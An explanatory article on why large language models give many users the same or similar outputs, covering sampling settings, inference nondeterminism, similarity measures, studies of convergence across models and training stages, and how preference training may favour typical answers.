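# When many users get the same AI output: shared errors, lost variety, credit and responsibility

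## What it means for many users to get the same output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Millions of people use the same few models, and many ask for similar things, such as a name for a cat, a metaphor for a poem or advice about a bad back. The replies often resemble one another. *Output convergence* is the tendency of a model, or of several models, to give the same or nearly the same answer when many different answers would be acceptable.

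Someone who asks an AI for a metaphor about time and gets "time is a river" has a serviceable metaphor, but cannot tell from the reply how many other people received it too. Convergence is a property of many answers taken together, so a single user has no way of seeing it.

### How a model picks its words

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, roughly four characters long. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In *sampling*, the software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the model as a tree of every text it could produce. The text a user reads is one path through this tree, and its probability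 is the product of the probabilities of the branches along that path.

*Temperature* is a setting that changes how adventurous the draw is. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before it applies the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. In the example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and with top-p at 0.5 the software chooses only between the first two.

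Most people who use a chatbot never see these settings, and developers who build on the models are losing access to them. Google has deprecated temperature and top-p from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and setting them on those models has no effect. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, users who send the same prompt don't always get the same text. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model at temperature 0 and got 80 different versions of the reply. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 replies continued with "Queens,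 New York" and 8 with "New York City". The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference decides which one is chosen, and all the text after it can change. In models that write out long reasoning before they answer, these differences can even change whether the answer is right, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). When Horace He fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical.

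Two users can easily get the same idea in different words, because one idea has many possible wordings and their probabilities add up. Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor about time, and 80% of its probability is spread thinly over thousands of sentences that compare time to a river. Two users will almost never get the same sentence, but both will get a river 64% of the time. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows the effect on a small scale. In its example, a model gives one unconventional cat name in each of six responses, three at a low temperature and three at a medium one. The surname and phrasing vary, but all six cats are called Sir Whiskerflame.

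Training sets these probabilities in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, notes in its glossary that a model at this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example requests paired with good replies. In *preference training*, people or other models compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The last two stages are part of *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and can considerably change how often the model gives each answer.

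### Same words, same idea, same style, same conclusion

People who complain that "AI always says the same thing" may have any of four things in mind.

Outputs can match in wording, idea, style or conclusion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and two Qwen models returned identical wording: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Much more often, outputs share an idea but not the wording, as when a hundred differently worded metaphors all compare time to a river. Two replies can also have the same length, cheerful register and rhythm while one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. And two replies can reach the same conclusion by different methods. For example, one might list the divisors of 196 and the other work from its prime factors,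 and both would find nine divisors.

Any of these kinds of sameness can occur without the others. Two programs may differ on every line and compute the same result. Two letters to a tenant may differ only in the word "not" and lead to opposite conclusions. Which kind matters depends on the concern. A wrong dose does the same harm however it is phrased, whereas a dispute over copying depends largely on the wording.

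### Counting agreement

Suppose a model gives three acceptable answers to a request, 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The most common one is the *modal answer*. If a million people send the request, about 500,000 get the modal answer. The standard deviation is 500, so the count will nearly always be within 1,500 of 500,000.

The *matching probability* is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool are the same. Both users get the first answer with probability 0.5 × 0.5, both get the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3, and both get the third with probability 0.2 × 0.2:

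$$0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$$

Two users picked at random from the million therefore have a 38% chance of holding the same answer. This matching probability can vary even when the modal share stays the same. With a modal share of 50%, it could be barely above 25%, if the other half of the users are scattered over thousands of answers, or as high as 50%, if they all get one rival answer. The modal share is usually the more useful figure for shared mistakes, because it gives the proportion of users who are wrong together when the most common answer is wrong.

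Temperature changes the matching probability only modestly. If each of the three answers were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the matching probability from 0.38 to 0.50. Raising the temperature to 2 would lower the probability only to about 0.35, because with three answers it cannot fall below a third. Real vocabularies contain many other unlikely tokens that a model could pick at high temperature, but many of those are nonsense. Rios-Sialer cites earlier work in which higher temperature added more incoherence than novelty.

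The result also depends on what counts as the same output. Among He's 1,000 replies about Feynman, the most common version appeared 78 times, so the matching probability for the full text cannot exceed 7.8%. The matching probability for the wording of the birthplace is 98.4%. Even the replies that word the birthplace differently don't disagree about where Feynman was born, since Queens is part of New York City.

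The repetition described so far is *within-model repetition*, in which one model gives similar answers each time anyone asks it the same thing. *Cross-model convergence* means that models from different developers give similar answers to the same request. To get the probability that two models match, one multiplies their shares for each answer and adds the products. If both models give answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a user of one and a user of the other match 38% of the time, the same rate as if they had used the same model. If the second model's shares are in reverse order, the figure is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.10, or 29%. Two models could each give the same answer every time and never match each other. Someone who asks a second chatbot for a second opinion is relying on low cross-model convergence, at least in the models' errors, and testing either model alone can't measure that.

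People's own work can stay varied even when they get similar AI outputs, because they may reject suggestions, rewrite them, or mix them with their own ideas. But *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites studies in which people who used a model as a creative aid came up with more similar ideas. Finding out whether people's work has become more alike requires evidence about what they write, because counting similar chatbot replies doesn't measure how people use them.

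Shares are easy to count when the answers are short, like cat names. For paragraphs, researchers usually use *embedding similarity*. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts close in meaning and form get similar lists. The score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

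Whether a similarity score of 0.75 is high depends on the *baseline*, the amount of agreement one would expect without the effect under test. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a median similarity of about 0.11 between replies to unrelated requests. Pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Answering the same request, in the same language and at a similar length, therefore accounts for a large part of the score. A score of 0.75 looks like near-duplication when compared with unrelated replies, but it is about what two different ideas score when they answer the same request.

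A baseline drawn from people would be even better, because people also repeat each other. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people often complete the phrase "as busy as a ___" the same way, and that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time.

Embedding scores also match human judgement only roughly. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had 11 people label 105 pairs of replies as the same or meaningfully different. A vocabulary measure had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the majority verdict and an embedding measure had 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with a single right answer, the embedding measure's correlation was only 0.43, presumably because it picks up differences in phrasing that readers ignore. Language models acting as judges reached 0.90 to 0.94 once the researchers told them which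 kind of difference matters for each kind of request. The study is small, but its results are in the expected direction.

### When sameness helps and when it costs something

Whether users should get different answers, and which differences matter, depends on the request. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types, and a small change of wording can move a request from one type to another. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, and every user should get it. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty right answers. If a chatbot gives everyone the same one, no user has grounds for complaint, but the answers as a group lose most of their variety. The loss is plainer when every request for a joke gets a knock-knock joke.

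Dhingra sorts output diversity by the purpose an answer serves. When the purpose is factual correctness, variation between replies is a fault, since at most one of two contradictory answers can be true. A model should also be consistent about safety, withholding a dangerous dosage however the user phrases the request. Repetition is a fault when the user wants something useful or new, as in brainstorming or fiction. The last purpose is the fair representation of people, where repeated defaults exclude anyone who doesn't fit them. In Rios-Sialer's experiment, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to write about a woman in a relationship with a man when asked for a love story about a nurse. One such story is fine, but a very large number of them with hardly any exceptions gives a skewed picture of nurses.

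One request can serve several purposes, as in Dhingra's example, "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The facts about drug interactions and dose limits should be the same for everyone, while the treatments suggested should range widely. Dhingra's scheme shows where such demands conflict but does not specify how to resolve the conflicts.

Equal treatment is another reason to want users to get the same output. Two people in identical circumstances who ask a government chatbot whether they qualify for a benefit should get the same reply. Dhingra notes that a company whose chatbot answers the same question inconsistently faces a compliance failure.

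People want factual answers to be true, and they welcome agreement only because true answers to the same question agree. A model can be perfectly consistent and still give every user the same wrong dose.

But sameness can also cause losses, both practical and cultural. A distinctive shop name stops being distinctive once a thousand shops have it. Some advice, such as a tip about a quiet beach, works only while few people follow it. On contested questions, a shared answer gives everyone a single view, and a balanced answer only partly solves this. Dhingra distinguishes variety across replies from variety within one reply, and observes that current models lean towards the latter, combining several perspectives in one answer. Each reader then sees a range of views, but everyone may see the same range, with the same omissions.

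In the earlier example of a million users, half hold the same answer. If that answer is wrong, they all share the error. If it is only the most common of many good answers, the group loses variety. The shared answer also raises the questions of what each user can claim credit for and who is responsible for the combined effects of all the copies.

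## How similar the outputs are

Most of the current argument over output convergence starts from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 language models on real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They started with 37,426 short English queries and kept the 26,070 that have no single right answer, a set they named Infinity-Chat. Of these, 58% ask for creative content and 15% for brainstorming. The experiments used 100 of the queries, and each model answered each query 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9.

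To measure how much each model repeated itself, the researchers took its 50 replies to a single query, computed the embedding similarity of every pair, and averaged the scores. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of these sets of replies. Random pairs of replies from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were almost as similar as replies from the same model, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some of the overlap was word for word. When writing about a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

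In the paper's leading example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted all 1,250 metaphors and reported that the points formed just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

### One river and a long tail

The two-cluster description is wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look more inventive. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also analyzed 2,150 of the original metaphors, from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared.

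Jiang and colleagues saw the two clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, which have far more dimensions. They made the plot with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the two directions in which the points spread out most and discards the rest. In the new data, those two directions held only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so a plot of them leaves out most of the differences between replies. Schaeffer and colleagues then ran three clustering methods on the full embeddings, and none produced two groups. One method produced between 22 and 41 groups per topic, but the exact counts mean little because they change with each method's settings.

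For a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, note what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new replies and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6% of the new replies, behind the river, the sculptor and the pickpocket. Weaving appeared in 3.3% of the originals, behind the river and the thief. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. In all, the new replies contained 37 different comparisons and the originals 144.

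The long list of rare comparisons makes the replies look more varied than they were. Of the 750 new replies, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those lists. Of the 617 replies that used a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, so two users who each received one of these replies would both get a river 72% of the time. In the original data, nearly half of the 144 comparisons came from one model that answered with brainstormed lists.

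Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute the concentration, but they care about the shape of the distribution because it affects which remedy might work. If rarer metaphors already appear in response to the plain request, a different wording might draw out more of them. The researchers tested this in an experiment.

Time was also a favorable example because it was the least varied of the twelve topics when Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model's replies with one another. They had fixed the list, which included love, silence, food and the Internet, before collecting any data. In a separate labeling of all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the replies that the labeling model could classify. That is still a lot, but well below the river's 80% or 90%.

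Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the replies, and that embedding similarity may not capture all the creative variation. The second limitation matters more because most of the paper's measurements of sameness depend on embedding similarity.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Replies to unrelated requests typically have a similarity of 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 reaches 0.8. One of these pairs might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a hundred words on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be more alike than that, whether people or models wrote them, which is part of why 0.8 looks extreme by comparison.

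The stricter baseline is the median similarity between replies that answer the same request with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated it from the original replies in two ways. They got 0.70 when Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 replies to each of 15 requests by core idea, and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm grouped the replies to 50 requests. Of the pairs with different ideas, 20% score above 0.8 when the language model does the sorting, and 32% do when the algorithm does.

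A similarity above 0.8 therefore can't establish that two replies share an idea. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can get there too.

Part of the original finding still holds. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of their same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8 under min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, and the share under the ordinary settings was at least as high. The 61.2% share is 1.9 times the 32% figure and 3.1 times the 20% figure.

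Rough arithmetic indicates how large this excess is. If every pair sharing an idea passes 0.8, and 20% of pairs with different ideas also pass, then a little over half of all pairs must share an idea for 61.2% to pass. If 32% of pairs with different ideas pass, at least 43% of all pairs must share an idea. These percentages come from different mixes of models, queries and sampling settings, so the exact result is unreliable. Still, it suggests that two users of the same model may get the same idea about half the time, even on requests with endless acceptable answers.

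The stricter baseline could also be too strict, because all of its pairs came from models. If models share habits of length and phrasing that people lack, those habits raise the similarity of pairs with different ideas and hide some of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a sign of this in replies to unrelated requests, where pairs from the same model had a similarity of 0.111 and pairs from different models 0.109. A model's own style evidently adds almost nothing when the topics differ, though it might add more when the topic is the same.

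Researchers would need people's replies to the same requests to settle the matter, and no such collection exists. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather one in a small pilot with three prompts, but they left out the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the crowdsourced submissions.

Another measurement in *Artificial Hivemind* does not use the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 replies to each query, picked out the 50 most similar, and found that about eight of the 25 models had contributed to them. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote a reply. Eight is between these two figures, but there is no human baseline, because no one knows what 25 independent human writers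 would score.

The reanalysis reproduced the basic similarity figure. Replies from one model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805 across 15 models and twelve topics, so by this measure the newer models are no more varied than the ones Jiang and colleagues tested.

### Models and people on the same tests

Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, gave three standard creativity tests to people and to a range of models. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), has the detailed results for 102 people and seven models, each from a different company.

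In the Alternate Uses Task, participants list original uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In the Divergent Association Task, they list words that are as unrelated to one another as possible. In the Forward Flow test, they write a chain of words, each the first that the previous word brings to mind. Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on the first two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow.

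The models were much more alike as a group. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, where distance is 1 minus the embedding similarity. The effect size is the gap divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Test | Between two models | Between two people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
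| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

People and models answered the same questions, so the shared topic raises similarity in both groups and can't explain the gap between them. The form of the answers could explain some of it. On the Alternate Uses Task, models at first gave longer answers than people, and answers with a similar length and grammatical pattern tend to have more similar embeddings. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched, then compared only the one-word answers. The distance was then 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, a gap half the original size, with an effect size of 1.1. Single words behave differently from phrases in an embedding, so the halving is only approximate, but it suggests that both form and substance contribute.

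Asking for creativity narrowed the gap but did not close it. A system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request) that demanded bold answers and promised $200 for the top score raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576. Oddly, a system prompt that asked for bland and soulless answers also raised it, to 0.492.

Consulting a second company's chatbot for different ideas may not help much either. On a larger set of objects, responses from five of Meta's Llama models differed from one another about as much (0.441) as responses from different companies' models did (0.445). This is weak evidence, because the test included too few models to detect a modest difference.

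The main objection to *Artificial Hivemind* is that it has no human baseline. These results provide one, but only for models from around 2024 and for psychological tests, which involve tasks people seldom give a chatbot, such as listing unrelated words.

### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, in a fresh conversation every time. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then checked whether answers matched, without using embeddings.

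When the models were asked to name an item in a category, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees named, hammer for 95% of the tools, and rose for 92% of the flowers. Answers varied most for virtues, where the top answer, honesty, made up 23%. One prompt asked for a word without setting a category, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

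If two users each asked a randomly chosen model from the panel the tree question, both would get oak about 90% of the time. A user who checks one chatbot's choice of tree against another's therefore learns little from the second answer.

The one-word format doesn't seem to cause the agreement. When Parikh dropped the length instruction and took the first answer in each free reply, oak was still the answer 95% of the time and rose 85%. Names were an exception. The usual one-word answer for a painter was Picasso, but free replies usually gave Vincent van Gogh first, presumably because his name is harder to fit into one word.

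#### Scoring each model

Parikh also gave every model a score for how far its answers depart from everyone else's. The score of an answer $a$ is its *surprisal*:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. Adding 1 prevents an infinite score for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other models gave 800 answers naming ten kinds of tree, and 760 of those answers were oak. Oak scores $-\log_2(761/810)$, or 0.09 bits. A tree that appeared eight times scores 6.5 bits, and a tree that none of the other models named scores about 9.7. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

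Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, the least conventional. The next-highest score was 3.68, and 32% of Phi-4's answers matched no other model's. Models from the leading American labs and from the Chinese labs had nearly identical averages (1.54 and 1.59). Models that developers or hobbyists had tuned to have a particular persona averaged 2.50. Reasoning before answering made models more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average was 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning.

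A model can score high because its answers vary between samples or because it consistently gives answers that other models don't. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, scored 3.04 at normal settings but only 0.94 at temperature 0, the lowest of any model in that run. Its most likely answers are the usual ones, and its variety comes from looser sampling. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit eight times out of eight, so its users would get the same answers as one another but different answers from users of other models.

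Even when models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison. When Parikh asked 44 models for an *unusual* fruit in an earlier round, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

The panel counts every model once, however many people use it. Most people use mainstream assistants, which agree more than the others do. Across the 87 models from the major labs, the most common answer had an average share of 64%, against 56% for the other 18 models. Users therefore probably see somewhat more sameness than the figures for the whole panel indicate.

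#### Word frequency and human favorites

The census shows that word frequency mostly doesn't explain which answer models favor or how strongly they favor it. Parikh checked every answer against a list of how often words occur in English, and the models' favorite was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories. Potato is a more common word than carrot, yet it accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetables. When the models could pick any word, they produced 122 different ones, and "serendipity" ranks 113th among those by frequency. If models had drawn from the same candidates in proportion to word frequency, the favorite would have averaged 12% of the answers, but it averaged 63%. Frequency does have some influence, since more common words tended to get more answers within a category (an average rank correlation of 0.30).

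The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with published norms. For those norms, American undergraduates around 2004 listed members of each category, and researchers recorded what each student named first. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak was the first tree named by 31% of students. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of them, but it appeared only 3 times among 828 model answers.

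The clearest reversal was for countries. Two-thirds of the students named their own country, the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. People in the same situation can also give similar answers, and a model has no home country to bias its answer.

The comparison is imperfect because the students wrote down as many items as they could while the models gave one, and the 20 categories lean towards those with an obvious favorite. The students also all came from one country, and a broader sample of people would probably have agreed less, which would have widened the gap. The gap remains when each model is counted once instead of eight times. When Parikh did this for the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer took 75% of model votes, against 34% for people.

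The models and the students had the same favorite in only 5 of those 14 categories. This is evidence against the idea that models simply exaggerate what people already say most, although student favorites from 2004 are an imperfect guide to what people say now.

### Whether models are growing more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models from different companies gave more similar responses than older ones did, as measured by embedding distance. The study tested 68 models released from March 2023 to July 2026 on the Alternate Uses Task and the 100 Infinity-Chat queries. It sorted the models into nine successive release periods and compared models from different companies within each period. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat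 queries.

The direction of the change looks solid, since it held in all 1,000 reruns Patel and colleagues did with different models representing each company. But the change on ordinary requests is tiny. They took only one reply per model per prompt. They also left the effect of response length to future work, and that effect matters if newer models write at more similar lengths.

In the one-word census, the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from one release to the next. Claude did too, until some of its fifth-generation models became less conventional again. Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98 bits, about twice the score of Opus 4.5. Once Parikh separated small models from large ones, he found no clear trend across the major companies as a whole.

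*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Individual models became more repetitive, with replies growing more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Replies from different models grew less similar on 14 of 21 measures.

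Embedding similarity between models nevertheless rose, as it did for Patel and colleagues. The two papers can both be right, because newer models seem to agree more on the gist of a reply while differing more in its details, wording and layout.

### What each measure picks up

Embedding similarity is a rough measure of how alike two replies are in either content or form. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of Infinity-Chat replies for similarity. The embedding score had a correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of meaning, while a measure that matched the replies sentence by sentence reached 0.606. With ratings of form, the embedding score had a correlation of 0.140, which is not significantly different from zero. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, well above the Hivemind threshold, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5, on a scale where 1 meant as different as two answers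 to that question could be.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 requests. To put all their measures on one scale, they computed

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between different models' replies to a request, $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the distance between one model's own replies to it, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between random replies from the whole collection. If $N$ is 1, two different models are as close as one model is to itself. If $N$ is 0, they are no closer than random replies.

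$N$ was 0.905 for embedding similarity, 0.341 for BLEU (a measure of shared word sequences) and 0.115 for the way replies open. Replies from different developers' models are similar in meaning but mostly differ in wording, and each model has its own style of greeting, sign-off and page layout. *Artificial Hivemind* found identical mottoes and matching iPhone blurbs, but these aren't typical of how one company's model compares with another's.

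The 0.905 surely overstates the overlap in ideas, because its zero point is again based on random pairs, which are mostly replies to unrelated requests. The distances behind it are 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. In the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, different ideas in answer to the same request were about 0.3 apart. Replacing 0.895 with 0.3 would lower $N$ to about 0.62, though this is only a rough illustration because the two teams used different embedding models.

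Average embedding scores mainly show that replies share a subject and a gist. They can't distinguish a set of near-copies from a set with one dominant idea and a few exceptions. Labels such as "river" and "thief" show that replies share ideas, to the extent that the labeling model is reliable. The census shows that models make the same choices, but in a task so simple that the idea and the word are the same thing. The creativity tests show that models are more alike than people, though part of that gap is in the form of the answers. Together, these studies make a good case that models converge on ideas and default choices, both within and across companies. The case for shared wording across companies is much weaker. None of the studies tests whether models reach the same conclusions on questions that have a right answer, or whether they make the same mistakes.

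## Why models settle on the same answers, and what changes that

A company that wanted its chatbot to name trees other than oak would first need to know which part of the training makes oak so likely, and researchers disagree about that. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so pretraining may make the same answers likely in many of them. Supervised fine-tuning may narrow the range further, since it typically shows the model one polished reply per request. Preference training may narrow it the most, by moving probability toward whatever scores best. If the people who compare replies like familiar text, as they may, preference training rewards obvious answers because they are familiar.

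All four could be true at once. The dispute is over how much each contributes, which matters in practice because a developer can replace a batch of ratings far more easily than redo a pretraining run.

### What preference training does to equally good answers

Of the four accounts, the one about raters' taste comes with a formula. Many developers first train a *reward model*, which learns from raters' comparisons to give each reply $y$ a score, $r(y)$. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from just before this stage. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$, the training maximizes the average, over the model's own replies, of

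$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The same expression can take another form:

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Its average is highest when $\pi$ is proportional to the denominator, because the average log ratio between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible model under this objective is therefore

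$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

If two replies earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Preference training would therefore leave a 50/30/20 split among three equally good answers unchanged. But rewards are rarely exactly equal, and a small $\beta$ magnifies small gaps. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward lead of 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.

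Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add an assumption to this standard result. They propose that raters give typical text a bonus, which depends on how probable the text is under the reference model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the reply and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, substituting this reward gives

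$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor cancels, so each answer's new share is proportional to its old share raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, turns shares of 50/30/20 into about 78/17/5. The matching probability rises from 0.38 to 0.64, and about 780,000 of the million users in the earlier example now get the most common answer, up from 500,000. For single-token answers, this is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/3.

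The example treats each answer as one fixed text. The formula sharpens the distribution over texts, but people mostly care about ideas, and one idea can be worded in many ways. Suppose one idea has a 50% share spread evenly over 100 wordings, and another has a 30% share spread evenly over 10. Each wording of the second idea is six times as likely as each wording of the first, and raising these probabilities to the power of 3 makes the second idea about 22 times as likely overall. The typicality bonus can therefore make the most common idea less likely than a rarer one, if the common idea has enough different wordings.

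### How good the evidence for the bonus is

To test whether raters favor typical text, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a public set of rated replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The paper measured typicality with a *base model*, a model that has only gone through pretraining. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Each standard deviation of extra typicality raised a reply's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

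That is decent evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero, but it does not establish how much sharpening to expect, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply and the estimate uses the average per token. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula, with $\beta$ at 0.1, gives a power of 6.7, which turns 50/30/20 into roughly 97/3/0. But for replies of 100 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is a hundred times smaller, so the power is about 1.06 and the shares barely move, to 51/30/19.

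Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Clear, fluent writing tends to be probable, so part of the apparent bonus may be for clarity and fluency, which readers have good reason to want.

Another test compared five base models with the labels in four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 had labeled one of the datasets, so the preference for typical text isn't limited to human raters.

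The derivation also uses the same model as the reference for the penalty and as the measure of typicality. In practice, the reference has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, while raters' sense of what is typical may be closer to the base model. If so, preference training multiplies the fine-tuned model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, and this can change which answer is most probable.

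### Convergence before preference training

Most of the convergence seems to happen before preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested four models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. Each copy answered each of 100 Infinity-Chat queries 50 times. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity of a model's replies was already above 0.7 for most queries. Preference training with DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The queries that drew the most similar replies were largely the same throughout, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

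On its own this is weak evidence about ideas, since two replies with different ideas score about 0.7. The metaphor experiments in the same paper are more useful because they count what each reply compares its topic to.

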